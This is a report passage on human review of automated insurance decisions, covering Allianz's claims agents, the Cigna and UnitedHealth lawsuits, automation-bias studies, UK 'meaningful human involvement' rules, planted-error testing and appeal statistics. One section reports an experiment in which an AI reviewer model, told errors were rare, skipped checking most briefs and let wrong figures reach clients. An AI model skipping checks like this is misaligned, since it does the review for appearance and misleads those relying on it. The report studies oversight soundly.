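In July 2025 Allianz introduced Project Nemo in Australia, where storms often cause power cuts that spoil the food in people's fridges. The system uses seven AI agents to handle food spoilage claims below AU$500. One checks whether the policy covers the claim, another checks whether there was severe weather at the address, and others look for fraud or calculate the payment. The agents finish within minutes, and then an employee makes the final decision on the payout.

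This design is cautious by the standards of the British survey, because a person approves the outcome even though the sums are small. It may even be too cautious. If a review cost AU$40 and prevented an average error of AU$10, the insurer would do better to pay automatically and review only the refusals. But a new system has no record, and a few months of reviewed cases are a cheap way to build one, provided that Allianz records how often employees change the result. The AU$500 limit also caps the damage from errors during that period.

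Fast payment also protects customers here. A family that has lost all its food may not be able to wait a week for AU$300, so a queue for human approval after a large storm could hurt the family more than an occasional wrong amount.

#### American health insurers

In June 2025, dozens of American health insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Cigna, made a joint pledge on prior authorization. From 2027, they aim to give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time if the doctor has sent all the necessary documents. Approving a request in real time leaves no time for an employee to read the documents. The insurers also affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review every request that the insurers decline to approve for clinical reasons.

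So the companies' pledge has the same asymmetry as the laws in several states, and the same gap for refusals that aren't clinical. It specifies who reviews the request, but not how long the review takes or what the reviewer reads.

### Harm to the customer or cost to the insurer

These accounts fit the customer-impact principle fairly well for refusals. The health insurers require a professional for clinical refusals, and Lemonade's promise not to let AI reject claims also protects the customer, whatever its exact scope.

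The familiar thresholds for automated payments are a maximum claim value and a fraud score, both of which mainly protect the insurer. But large claims also tend to involve large losses for the customer, so a value limit often sends cases with serious effects on customers to human review, even though that isn't its main purpose.

The two purposes diverge in cases like these, which are invented:

| Decision | Review based on value and fraud | Review based on harm to the customer |
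|---|---|---|
| Pay a €6,000 repair bill in full, with no dispute | A person approves it | Software can pay |
| Refuse €90 for lost heart medication | Nobody looks | A person decides before the refusal |
| Offer €700 to an injured passenger in exchange for ending the claim | Nobody looks | A person checks the medical evidence first |
| Delay €1,200 in wage replacement because of a doubtful fraud score | An investigator looks when free | A person looks within days |

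The injured passenger's case shows why an insurer needs an injury threshold as well as a value threshold. A sore neck may need months of treatment, and by the time that becomes clear, the passenger has signed away any further claim. The model's low offer keeps the case under the value threshold, just as the low repair estimate kept Ruth's claim away from an adjuster.

Vulnerability is harder to use as a threshold for review because insurers often don't know which customers are vulnerable. A customer may not mention depression in a claim for a broken window. Insurers can still act on what they know, such as a request for large-print letters. None of the large surveys reports how many insurers use injury or vulnerability to trigger review. Without that figure, regulators can only infer from a few companies' descriptions whether review increases with harm.

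In EIOPA's survey of generative AI, insurers' main reason for adopting the technology was to improve efficiency and cut costs, although more than half also wanted to improve customers' experience. An insurer that automates to save money will be tempted to keep reviewers where they save money too, so a high level of review is weak evidence that customers are protected until one knows which decisions the reviewers see. Insurers with this motive don't necessarily neglect customers, since a faster payment can benefit both.

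### What the percentages count

Suppose three insurers each use software to deny 10,000 claims a year. At the first, adjusters read every file before the denial is sent. The second has an analyst who watches the denial rate and can switch the software off, and the third has a committee that approved the software in January. All three can report "human oversight", although adjusters reviewed 10,000 denials at the first insurer and none at the other two.

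Percentages of systems can mislead in a different way. Take an insurer with 20 systems, of which 19 need a person's approval and make 1,000 decisions a year each. The last one is automated and makes 500,000:

Systems with a human in the loop: 19 ÷ 20 = 95%

Decisions with a human in the loop: 19,000 ÷ 519,000 ≈ 3.7%

EIOPA's 64% and the Bank of England's 55% are both shares of uses, so they don't show what share of customers had a person look at their case. The share of uses and the share of customers are likely to differ widely in practice, because insurers tend to automate their most frequent decisions first, where the savings are.

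Insurers also have a reason to give their supervisor a reassuring answer. Saying that nobody checks their denials would invite an inspection, so it is safer to say that "a human remains in the loop", which is usually true of some part of the process. The person who fills in the form may also work in compliance and know the written procedure better than how staff handle claims in practice. Answers can therefore be misleading without being dishonest. Supervisors can test them by reading files, and the British regulator has begun to publish what it learns at firms. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from supervisory work, live testing and talks with the industry.

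A better survey question would be how many adverse decisions took effect last year, how many of them an employee had examined first, and how many the employee had changed. Ruth's insurer could answer it from its own records. Of 8,000 claims a month, software denies 800 without review. If adjusters deny another 400 of the 2,200 claims they handle, people have examined 400 of the 1,200 denials, or one in three. The 5,000 automatic payments need a separate count of customers who later proved they were owed more, because an underpaid customer like Ruth would otherwise look like a success.

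## Whether reviewers catch the model's errors

The rule for when a review is worth its cost depends on the share of wrong denials that reviewers notice. A survey can show that employees look at an insurer's denials, but not how many of the wrong ones they notice. Most studies of how people respond to wrong advice have tested doctors or paid online volunteers, and few have tested claims handlers or underwriters. The best evidence about insurance staff comes from an audit of how much they disagree with one another when working without software, and from two American lawsuits that are still undecided.

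### How people respond to wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. An adjuster makes the first kind by confirming a wrong denial, and the second by missing a problem in Ruth Keller's €1,850 repair estimate because the software did not flag it. Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent, since nothing on the screen prompts the adjuster to look again.

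Researchers first described the bias in aviation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained the bias as a problem of attention. People have limited attention and give less of it to whatever a machine seems to be handling. If that is right, telling adjusters to be careful will not help much while they have 80 files to finish by evening.

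*Augmentation or erosion?* says an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of the effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
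|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If an insurer's model made 40 wrong denials, reviewers who performed like the very experienced radiologists would correct about 18 of them, and those who performed like the inexperienced ones about eight. For the €3,000 denial in the earlier example, review was worthwhile only if reviewers caught more than about 33% of errors, which only the most experienced group did. These figures don't predict how well insurers' reviewers would do, because nearly a third of the later suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong, and few insurers would tolerate that. Part of each gap in accuracy also comes from the help that correct suggestions gave.

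Reviewers may defer to advice from people as well as from machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A doctor reviewing a recommendation to end care may therefore need as much protection from its influence when it comes from a nurse as when it comes from a computer.

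Other evidence suggests that the bias is weaker in people who know their job and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts reading scans, so expertise doesn't always prevent the bias. Adjusters know their work, as the experts did, but many have targets for how many files they close, which gives them the same reason to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

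Studies with language models point both ways too:

- A randomized trial found significant automation bias in doctors who used a leading language model for diagnosis, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.
- In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, but wrong support pushed accuracy below what people achieved without any, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports.
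- *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 trainee radiologists on written cases and found much less bias among the more senior ones, though 20 people is a small sample.

The most encouraging result is from a randomized trial in cardiology. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses, and that doctors supervising the model caught most of them. Doctors working with the model also made fewer errors overall. However, the cardiologists themselves reported the 6.5%, so the figure excludes any fabrications they missed.

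The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many claims systems also make correcting the model take extra effort. If an adjuster can confirm a denial with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it, some wrong denials will stand because overturning them is more work.

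### How much insurance staff disagree without software

A reviewer who misses errors may still do better than an adjuster working alone. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe audits at a large insurance company. Its executives wrote realistic cases, then underwriters independently set premiums and claims adjusters independently estimated the cost of claims. For every pair of professionals who judged the same case, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two.

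Executives expected a difference of about 10%. The median was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. If one underwriter asks for $9,500, a typical colleague might ask for $16,700:

($16,700 − $9,500) ÷ $13,100 ≈ 55%

When two reviewers would price the same application differently, the customer's price depends partly on which of them is free that day, and neither reviewer can see this effect. A model usually produces the same figure when given the same facts twice, which is an advantage over people.

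But the audits measured disagreement, not error. Ruth's price model is perfectly consistent, yet it has overcharged every city driver. The professionals also had to estimate large, uncertain sums. They would surely agree more often on whether a policy covers a stolen phone.

Disagreement on this scale makes overrides hard to interpret. An adjuster who raises a settlement from €4,000 to €5,500 may have found an error or may simply be more generous. An insurer can check by giving the original file to a second adjuster who sees neither figure. If second adjusters also arrive at about €5,500 in most such cases, the overrides are probably corrections. If their figures are scattered on both sides of €4,000, customers are getting higher settlements because of which adjuster happened to review their claim.

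For injury settlements and other large estimates, an insurer could also average two adjusters' independent judgements. This reduces random variation by about 30%, but it doesn't reduce errors that both adjusters share.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is not among those for which Cigna pays for that treatment, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* recounts. That amounts to very little medical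 work:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

Two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours.

Patients who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Cigna has described PxDx as simple sorting technology for low-cost tests and procedures that patients have already had. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but what PxDx is called doesn't change how much a doctor could check in 1.2 seconds.

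If ProPublica's average is right, the doctors had no time to read anything that might have changed their minds, so automation bias was not the problem. The average does not show how many of the denials were wrong. A list that matches tests to diagnoses could be right nearly every time, but a doctor who did not open the file had no way of knowing when it was wrong.

The court has not decided whether the sign-offs were lawful. Its order of 31 March 2025 dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits. It also dismissed the other claims of three patients, because the judge accepted Cigna's argument that they had no standing to complain about PxDx. The other three could continue with claims under the federal law on employee benefits and California's law on unfair competition. One of them left the case on 12 August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two named plaintiffs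 remain.

No judge has yet allowed the patients suing Cigna to represent other patients as a class. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the patients request this by 29 October 2026 and that arguments over the request continue until March 2027. Trial was set for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and a second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut, so the public may eventually learn how long the doctors actually spent reviewing claims.

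### UnitedHealth and the forecast length of stay

The UnitedHealth lawsuit is about whether staff were free to disagree with a model. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to forecast, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients with Medicare Advantage plans and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the software "in place of real medical professionals" and knew that it had a 90% error rate.

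The plaintiffs took the 90% from the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed, which is not the model's error rate. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials, ten patients appeal and nine win, then nine denials were wrong and one was right. Nobody has examined the other 990, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.9% to 99.9%. Posts were still presenting the figure as breaking news in September 2026, when Wendell Potter, an industry critic who used to work for Cigna, explained in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) that they were nearly three years late.

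The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed staff who deviated from the software's recommendations. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted stays to end within 1% of the forecast. For a 20-day forecast, that is less than five hours, so the target would have left almost no room for a patient who recovered slowly.

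UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient "without relying on nH Predict". Coordinators do use the forecasts to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, according to the memorandum.

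Even if all of that is true, the forecast could affect who loses care. Suppose, to take invented figures, that doctors wrongly end care in 5% of the reviews that reach them. A patient whose case reaches a doctor once has a 5% chance of a wrong denial. One whose case reaches a doctor three times, because the forecast suggested an early discharge, has a much higher chance:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The doctors might never see the forecast, but they would know that a colleague had been unable to approve the care. Gaube's experiment suggests that a colleague's doubts can sway people as much as software can.

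Here, too, no court has decided the main factual dispute, which is whether the nH Predict software decided anyone's coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, how an internal AI board oversaw it, and how the company paid and disciplined the coordinators and doctors. She did not order it to produce the source code (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

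The order cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. naviHealth started this work for UnitedHealth in July 2019. The timing is suspicious, but naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as software, and a higher denial rate does not show which denials were wrong.

UnitedHealth Group denies all liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in September. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to apply for class status, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. The documents on pay and discipline could be the most useful evidence from either lawsuit, because doctors may not use their formal authority to disagree if doing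 so hurts their careers.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Both companies can name a doctor who was responsible for each denial, but Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such arrangements can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They don't reliably spot a model's mistakes, and they often make the result worse when they override it. The requirement then legitimizes flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its model by pointing to the person who checks it. It also shifts the blame to that person, who didn't choose the model and can't fix it.

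The argument also applies to insurers. If 20 of every 100 recommendations a model makes to stop disability benefits are wrong, no board would let it act alone. The model may seem acceptable if a specialist signs each decision, but if the specialist corrects a fifth of the errors, 16 of those 100 people still lose money they are owed.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using the model at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, rather than simply removing the reviewers. The public could then review that evidence before the agency went ahead.

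People can sometimes catch a model's errors, as the cardiologists apparently did. This limits Green's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because an insurer would still have to find out whether its own reviewers are more like the cardiologists or the inexperienced radiologists.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that lawmakers put people into automated processes for several purposes besides correcting errors. A reviewer can explain a decision, take responsibility for it, slow a process down or treat the customer with respect. But Crootof and her colleagues also want lawmakers to state which purpose a reviewer is meant to serve and to give the reviewer what that purpose requires. By ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors served none of these purposes.

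The value of a weak reviewer also depends on the alternative. If a state repealed its rule that a doctor must decide denials, some insurers would let software deny claims with nobody involved. A weak reviewer is better than that, as long as nobody relaxes the tests on the model because a reviewer is there. If an insurer withdrew the model instead, adjusters would decide alone, and the *Noise* audits show how much their decisions vary. To judge whether review helps, an insurer can compare the model alone, the adjuster alone and the two together on a few hundred old claims.

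Green is right about the main point for insurers, that a reviewer is not a safeguard until someone has measured which of the model's errors the reviewer catches. For the most severe harms, this is a reason to improve the review or withdraw the model, not to drop the reviewer.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK has gone further than most countries in defining what a reviewer must do. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they moved the law from a general ban on significant automated decisions towards permission with safeguards. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

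The Act leaves it to others to work out what "meaningful" requires. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can change the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
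- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

A person should review every decision, and the company should keep a record of each review. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some customers' cases unchecked. Designing the system does not count as review either, so an actuary who approves a pricing model has not taken part in any customer's quote. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once would also fail this standard, whatever their authority.

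The ICO lists evaluating, providing or denying insurance among the matters that can make a decision significant. An insurer may still automate such decisions if it provides the required safeguards, including a way for customers to contest the result. The rules are stricter if the decision depends even partly on health data. The insurer then needs either the customer's explicit consent, or a recognized public interest together with a contract or legal authority. The test of meaningful involvement therefore matters most in life, health and disability insurance, where a reviewer who merely approves the output could leave the company making unlawful decisions.

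The draft has a gap that customers would find odd. A system that only applies a simple rule that a person has set is not making its own decision. The ICO's example is a shop that accepts certain payment cards. Ruth's insurer uses such a rule to refuse cars with racing modifications, so her refusal might fall outside the law, although it would fall within the law if a model had refused her after weighing 40 factors.

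None of the five criteria in the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions covers whether the reviewer finds errors, so a conscientious, well-trained adjuster could meet them all and still miss most of the model's errors. The ICO (2026) also reports evidence that companies apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. The final guidance may differ from the draft, because the Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September 2026 (DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026)) and the regulator still described the guidance as "forthcoming" in mid-November (ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026)).

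### Working conditions that help reviewers

Reviewers can miss more errors when they believe the system rarely makes them, as an experiment with an AI reviewer shows. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked briefs before they went to a client. The drafts were wrong 30% of the time. When the researchers gave the reviewer that figure, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they told it the error rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a mistake, it corrected the mistake.

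All the failures in the study happened because the reviewer model did not look. The study tested only one reviewer model, and people may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to tell adjusters the measured error rate of the model they review instead of the vendor's claim. The result also applies directly to any insurer that has one AI system check another.

The experiments and the two lawsuits suggest six conditions for a useful review. The evidence behind them varies a great deal:

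| Condition | What could happen without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Doctors sign denials they have not read | Indirect: people correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort |
| The full file | The reviewer decides on a summary that leaves out a specialist's note | Indirect: the AI reviewer corrected every error it looked up |
| Authority to change the result | The reviewer can only pass on a concern | Mainly legal: the UK draft requires it |
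| No penalty for disagreeing | Staff follow a forecast to keep their jobs | Allegations against UnitedHealth, which it denies |
| An honest error rate for the model | The reviewer trusts it too much to check | One experiment, on an AI reviewer |
| A judgement recorded before seeing the output | The model's answer shapes the reviewer's | Experiments with people |

The last condition has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. It is also the most expensive condition, because the adjuster has to work through the whole file before getting any help from the model. An insurer that did this for every claim would save little by using the model. The expense is justified for a proposal to stop disability benefits, but not for a claim on a €90 suitcase.

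There is little experimental evidence that reviewers catch more errors when they have the authority to overturn the model's decisions and aren't penalized for using it, but insurers should not wait for a trial before introducing both. A reviewer who can't change a denial can't correct a wrong one. Penalties can be subtle. If a manager has to approve every denial an adjuster overturns but none that the adjuster confirms, an adjuster who disagrees with the model twice a day will soon seem difficult.

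Showing reviewers the reasons for a model's output, as many vendors do, is a more doubtful remedy because it can increase people's trust in a wrong answer. Explanations help when they make checking the answer easier than working it out alone. For example, an adjuster can check the date in "The policy ended on 3 March", but "High risk, based on claim pattern" contains nothing to check.

### Planted errors

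Insurers that monitor their reviewers usually count overrides. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 30 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 20 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 12.5% |

Team A protects customers and Team B mostly makes decisions worse, but the two teams look identical on a dashboard. The insurer can't calculate the last row from its normal records because it doesn't know which 40 recommendations were wrong.

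An insurer can measure how often reviewers catch the model's errors by planting known errors among their cases. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff watch. The insurer could take 100 old denials that later proved wrong, change the names, restore each file to what it contained at the time, and mix them into the normal queue. The software must intercept these cases after review so that no letter goes out. If reviewers overturn 60 of them, the detection rate is about 60%, and with 100 cases the true figure probably lies between 50% and 70%. The insurer can then use that rate in the rule for deciding which cases are worth reviewing.

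Planted errors also show why reviewers fail, if the reviewers record a judgement before seeing the model's output. Suppose they first judge that 80 of the 100 claims should be paid, but pay only 60 after seeing the recommendation to deny. They missed 20 errors because the files were hard to judge, which calls for training or better evidence. In another 20 cases, they abandoned a correct answer because of the model's recommendation, which is automation bias. Hiding the output for longer might prevent those 20 mistakes.

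*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted defects can make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. The obvious reason is that invented mistakes tend to be cruder than real ones. Old denials that customers overturned on appeal are more realistic, but those errors were also clear enough for somebody to notice. And the insurer can't plant an error that depends on a fact missing from the file, such as the bent beam behind Ruth's bumper.

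The planted errors also have to be rare, because reviewers will start looking for them if one file in ten contains one. At one per 100 files, an insurer that denies 800 claims a month would need more than a year to plant 100. A smaller sample supports a much weaker conclusion. If reviewers catch 30 out of 30 planted errors, they could still be missing up to 10% of errors, since statisticians estimate that limit by dividing three by the number of cases.

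Some of the planted cases should be correct denials, since a team that overturned every denial would otherwise score 100%. Measuring precisely how often reviewers wrongly overturn correct denials takes far more cases, because an error rate of 0.5% would produce an average of only one error in every 200 correct denials.

The results of planting errors are better used to improve the team's working conditions than to rank individual adjusters. For instance, managers could give reviewers twice as long per file for a few months, then plant errors again to see whether they catch more. With five planted errors each, a ranking would be mostly luck, and an adjuster worried about missing the next one could protect their score by overturning every doubtful denial.

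## Appeals, audits and monitoring after the decision

Reviewers miss some of a model's errors, and many automated decisions have no reviewer, so some wrong decisions will take effect. Customers can then appeal, and the insurer can audit a sample of past decisions and monitor the system's results. These checks cost less than reading every file beforehand, but they can replace earlier review only if people find most of the errors in time to correct them. According to the best American evidence, health insurers reversed only about one in five wrong denials within three months.

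### The steps of an appeal

Suppose a 79-year-old woman is in hospital with a broken hip, and her Medicare Advantage plan refuses to pay for a stay in a nursing facility.

A customer's appeal depends on a notice stating what the plan refused, how to object and by when. Customers who receive no notice seldom appeal. Ruth Keller's €1,550 looked like an approved claim, so her insurer had no obvious reason to tell her how to dispute it.

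She also needs reasons specific enough for her doctor to answer. "Does not meet the criteria" doesn't tell the doctor which facts to dispute. If the plan writes that she can walk 50 metres with a frame, the doctor can reply that she fell twice while trying.

Next, a person who took no part in the denial decides the case again, considering any new evidence. In Medicare Advantage, that person must be a doctor if the dispute is about medical necessity. Ideally, the second doctor forms a view before reading the first one's conclusion.

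If the plan still refuses, someone outside it can review the case. Medicare Advantage plans must send every denial they uphold to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. Patients in marketplace plans, which Americans buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, have to request this review, and only some disputes qualify. A British customer can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, usually after giving the insurer eight weeks to answer it. The ombudsman's final decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it.

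### The EU right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions, but that right is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to dispute. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, what the agency told her even suggested her credit was good. The agency refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

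The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. The explanation had to be clear enough for her to understand which of her data the agency had used and to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An insurer could write to a driver, "We would have accepted you if you had had two accidents, not three, in the last three years." A driver who had only two accidents would then know to dispute the insurer's count.

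Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer sees. The Court ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

The ruling should make appeals against automated refusals much more effective, but it covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. It doesn't help a claimant whose claim an adjuster actually decided. An explanation of one case also can't reveal a fault in the model. Ruth could learn that her city address raised her premium by half, but not that the correct increase was 20%.

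### How many people appeal and how many succeed

The fullest figures come from American health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organization, compiles them from data insurers must report. The table combines figures from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

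| Plans | What insurers denied | Share of denials that patients or doctors appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million requests for prior authorization | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025, six large insurers | 12% of standard requests for prior authorization | Not in the data | 67% |
| Marketplace, 2024 | 85 million claims for treatment already given by doctors and hospitals in the plan's network | Under 1% | 34% |
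| Marketplace, 2025, eight large insurers | 18% of standard requests for prior authorization | Not in the data | 43% |

The 2025 figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% isn't a trend. One marketplace row covers bills and the other covers requests for future treatment, so they aren't comparable either.

In Medicare Advantage, about 470,000 denials led to an appeal in 2024 and about 3.6 million did not. In marketplace plans, patients appealed roughly one denied claim in 320. Of 85 million denied claims, they took at least 5,881 to an outside reviewer. In a 2023 survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they had a right to an outside appeal.

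### Why success on appeal is not the error rate

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth treated the share of appeals that succeeded as the model's error rate, but that share leaves out denials that no one appealed. People with strong cases and determined doctors are more likely to appeal, so the denials they challenge are probably wrong more often than average.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the denial was wrong when the insurer made it. The doctor may have left out a test result and sent it later. The insurer may also concede for reasons unrelated to the patient's case. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that a Medicare Advantage plan's public quality rating suffers if an independent reviewer overrules it. A plan that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to concede them.

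This could partly explain an alarming result for nursing facilities. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For denials by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses nH Predict, the reversal rate was 97%. These rates don't cover the 82% of denials that nobody appealed.

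Finding the error rate of all denials requires a random sample of them. The HHS Office of Inspector General drew one for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It sampled 250 refusals of prior authorization from one week in June 2019, at 15 large insurers, and 247 were suitable for review. Coding experts checked each file against Medicare's rules. Doctors judged whether the care was necessary where that was in question, and a panel of three had to agree before a denial counted as wrong on medical grounds.

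An estimated 13.3% of the denials were wrong (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). In 2014–2016, insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed. Using that figure as the error rate for all denials would have overstated it by a factor of five or six.

The audit also shows how much appeals achieve. For the whole week, the estimates were:

Wrong denials: 1,631

Wrong denials that insurers reversed within three months: 343

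343 ÷ 1,631 ≈ 21%

Insurers in the sample reversed every wrong denial that someone appealed, but most people who were wrongly denied never appealed. These figures are from 2019. Patients appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019, so the share of wrong denials that are appealed may also have risen.

Insurers' clinical staff had supposedly reviewed these requests before denying them, so the 13.3% is also a reason not to rely on earlier review alone. Some of the errors came from the insurers' own rules. One plan refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a limit that Medicare's rules don't contain. A reviewer who applied the plan's rule faithfully would have confirmed the denial. The auditors caught the error because they checked the decision against Medicare's rules instead of the plan's.

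### Who does not appeal

An appeal takes time, energy and some confidence with paperwork, and a denial often reaches people when they have little of these. The Medicare Rights Center, the advocacy group that published *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, runs a helpline and hears from callers who don't know how to begin an appeal and from others who can't wait for the care. People with small claims have another reason to give up, since an hour spent writing letters may be worth more to them than a €40 claim.

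*Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers denied 2.11% of preventive-care claims from households earning under $30,000 a year, against 1.02% for those earning $100,000 or more. Denials due to billing errors were almost twice as common for the least educated patients as for the most educated. The study did not measure appeals, but if poorer and less educated patients are also less likely to appeal, an insurer that relies on appeals to find its errors will mostly correct those affecting richer and better-educated customers.

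### Audits and the 3/n rule

An audit by random sample doesn't depend on who complains. Auditors draw past decisions at random, decide each one again from the full file and count the errors. If they find none, the error rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

Suppose the true error rate is p. The chance that n random cases contain no error is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

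(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the auditors find no errors in 300 cases, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If the auditors find one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

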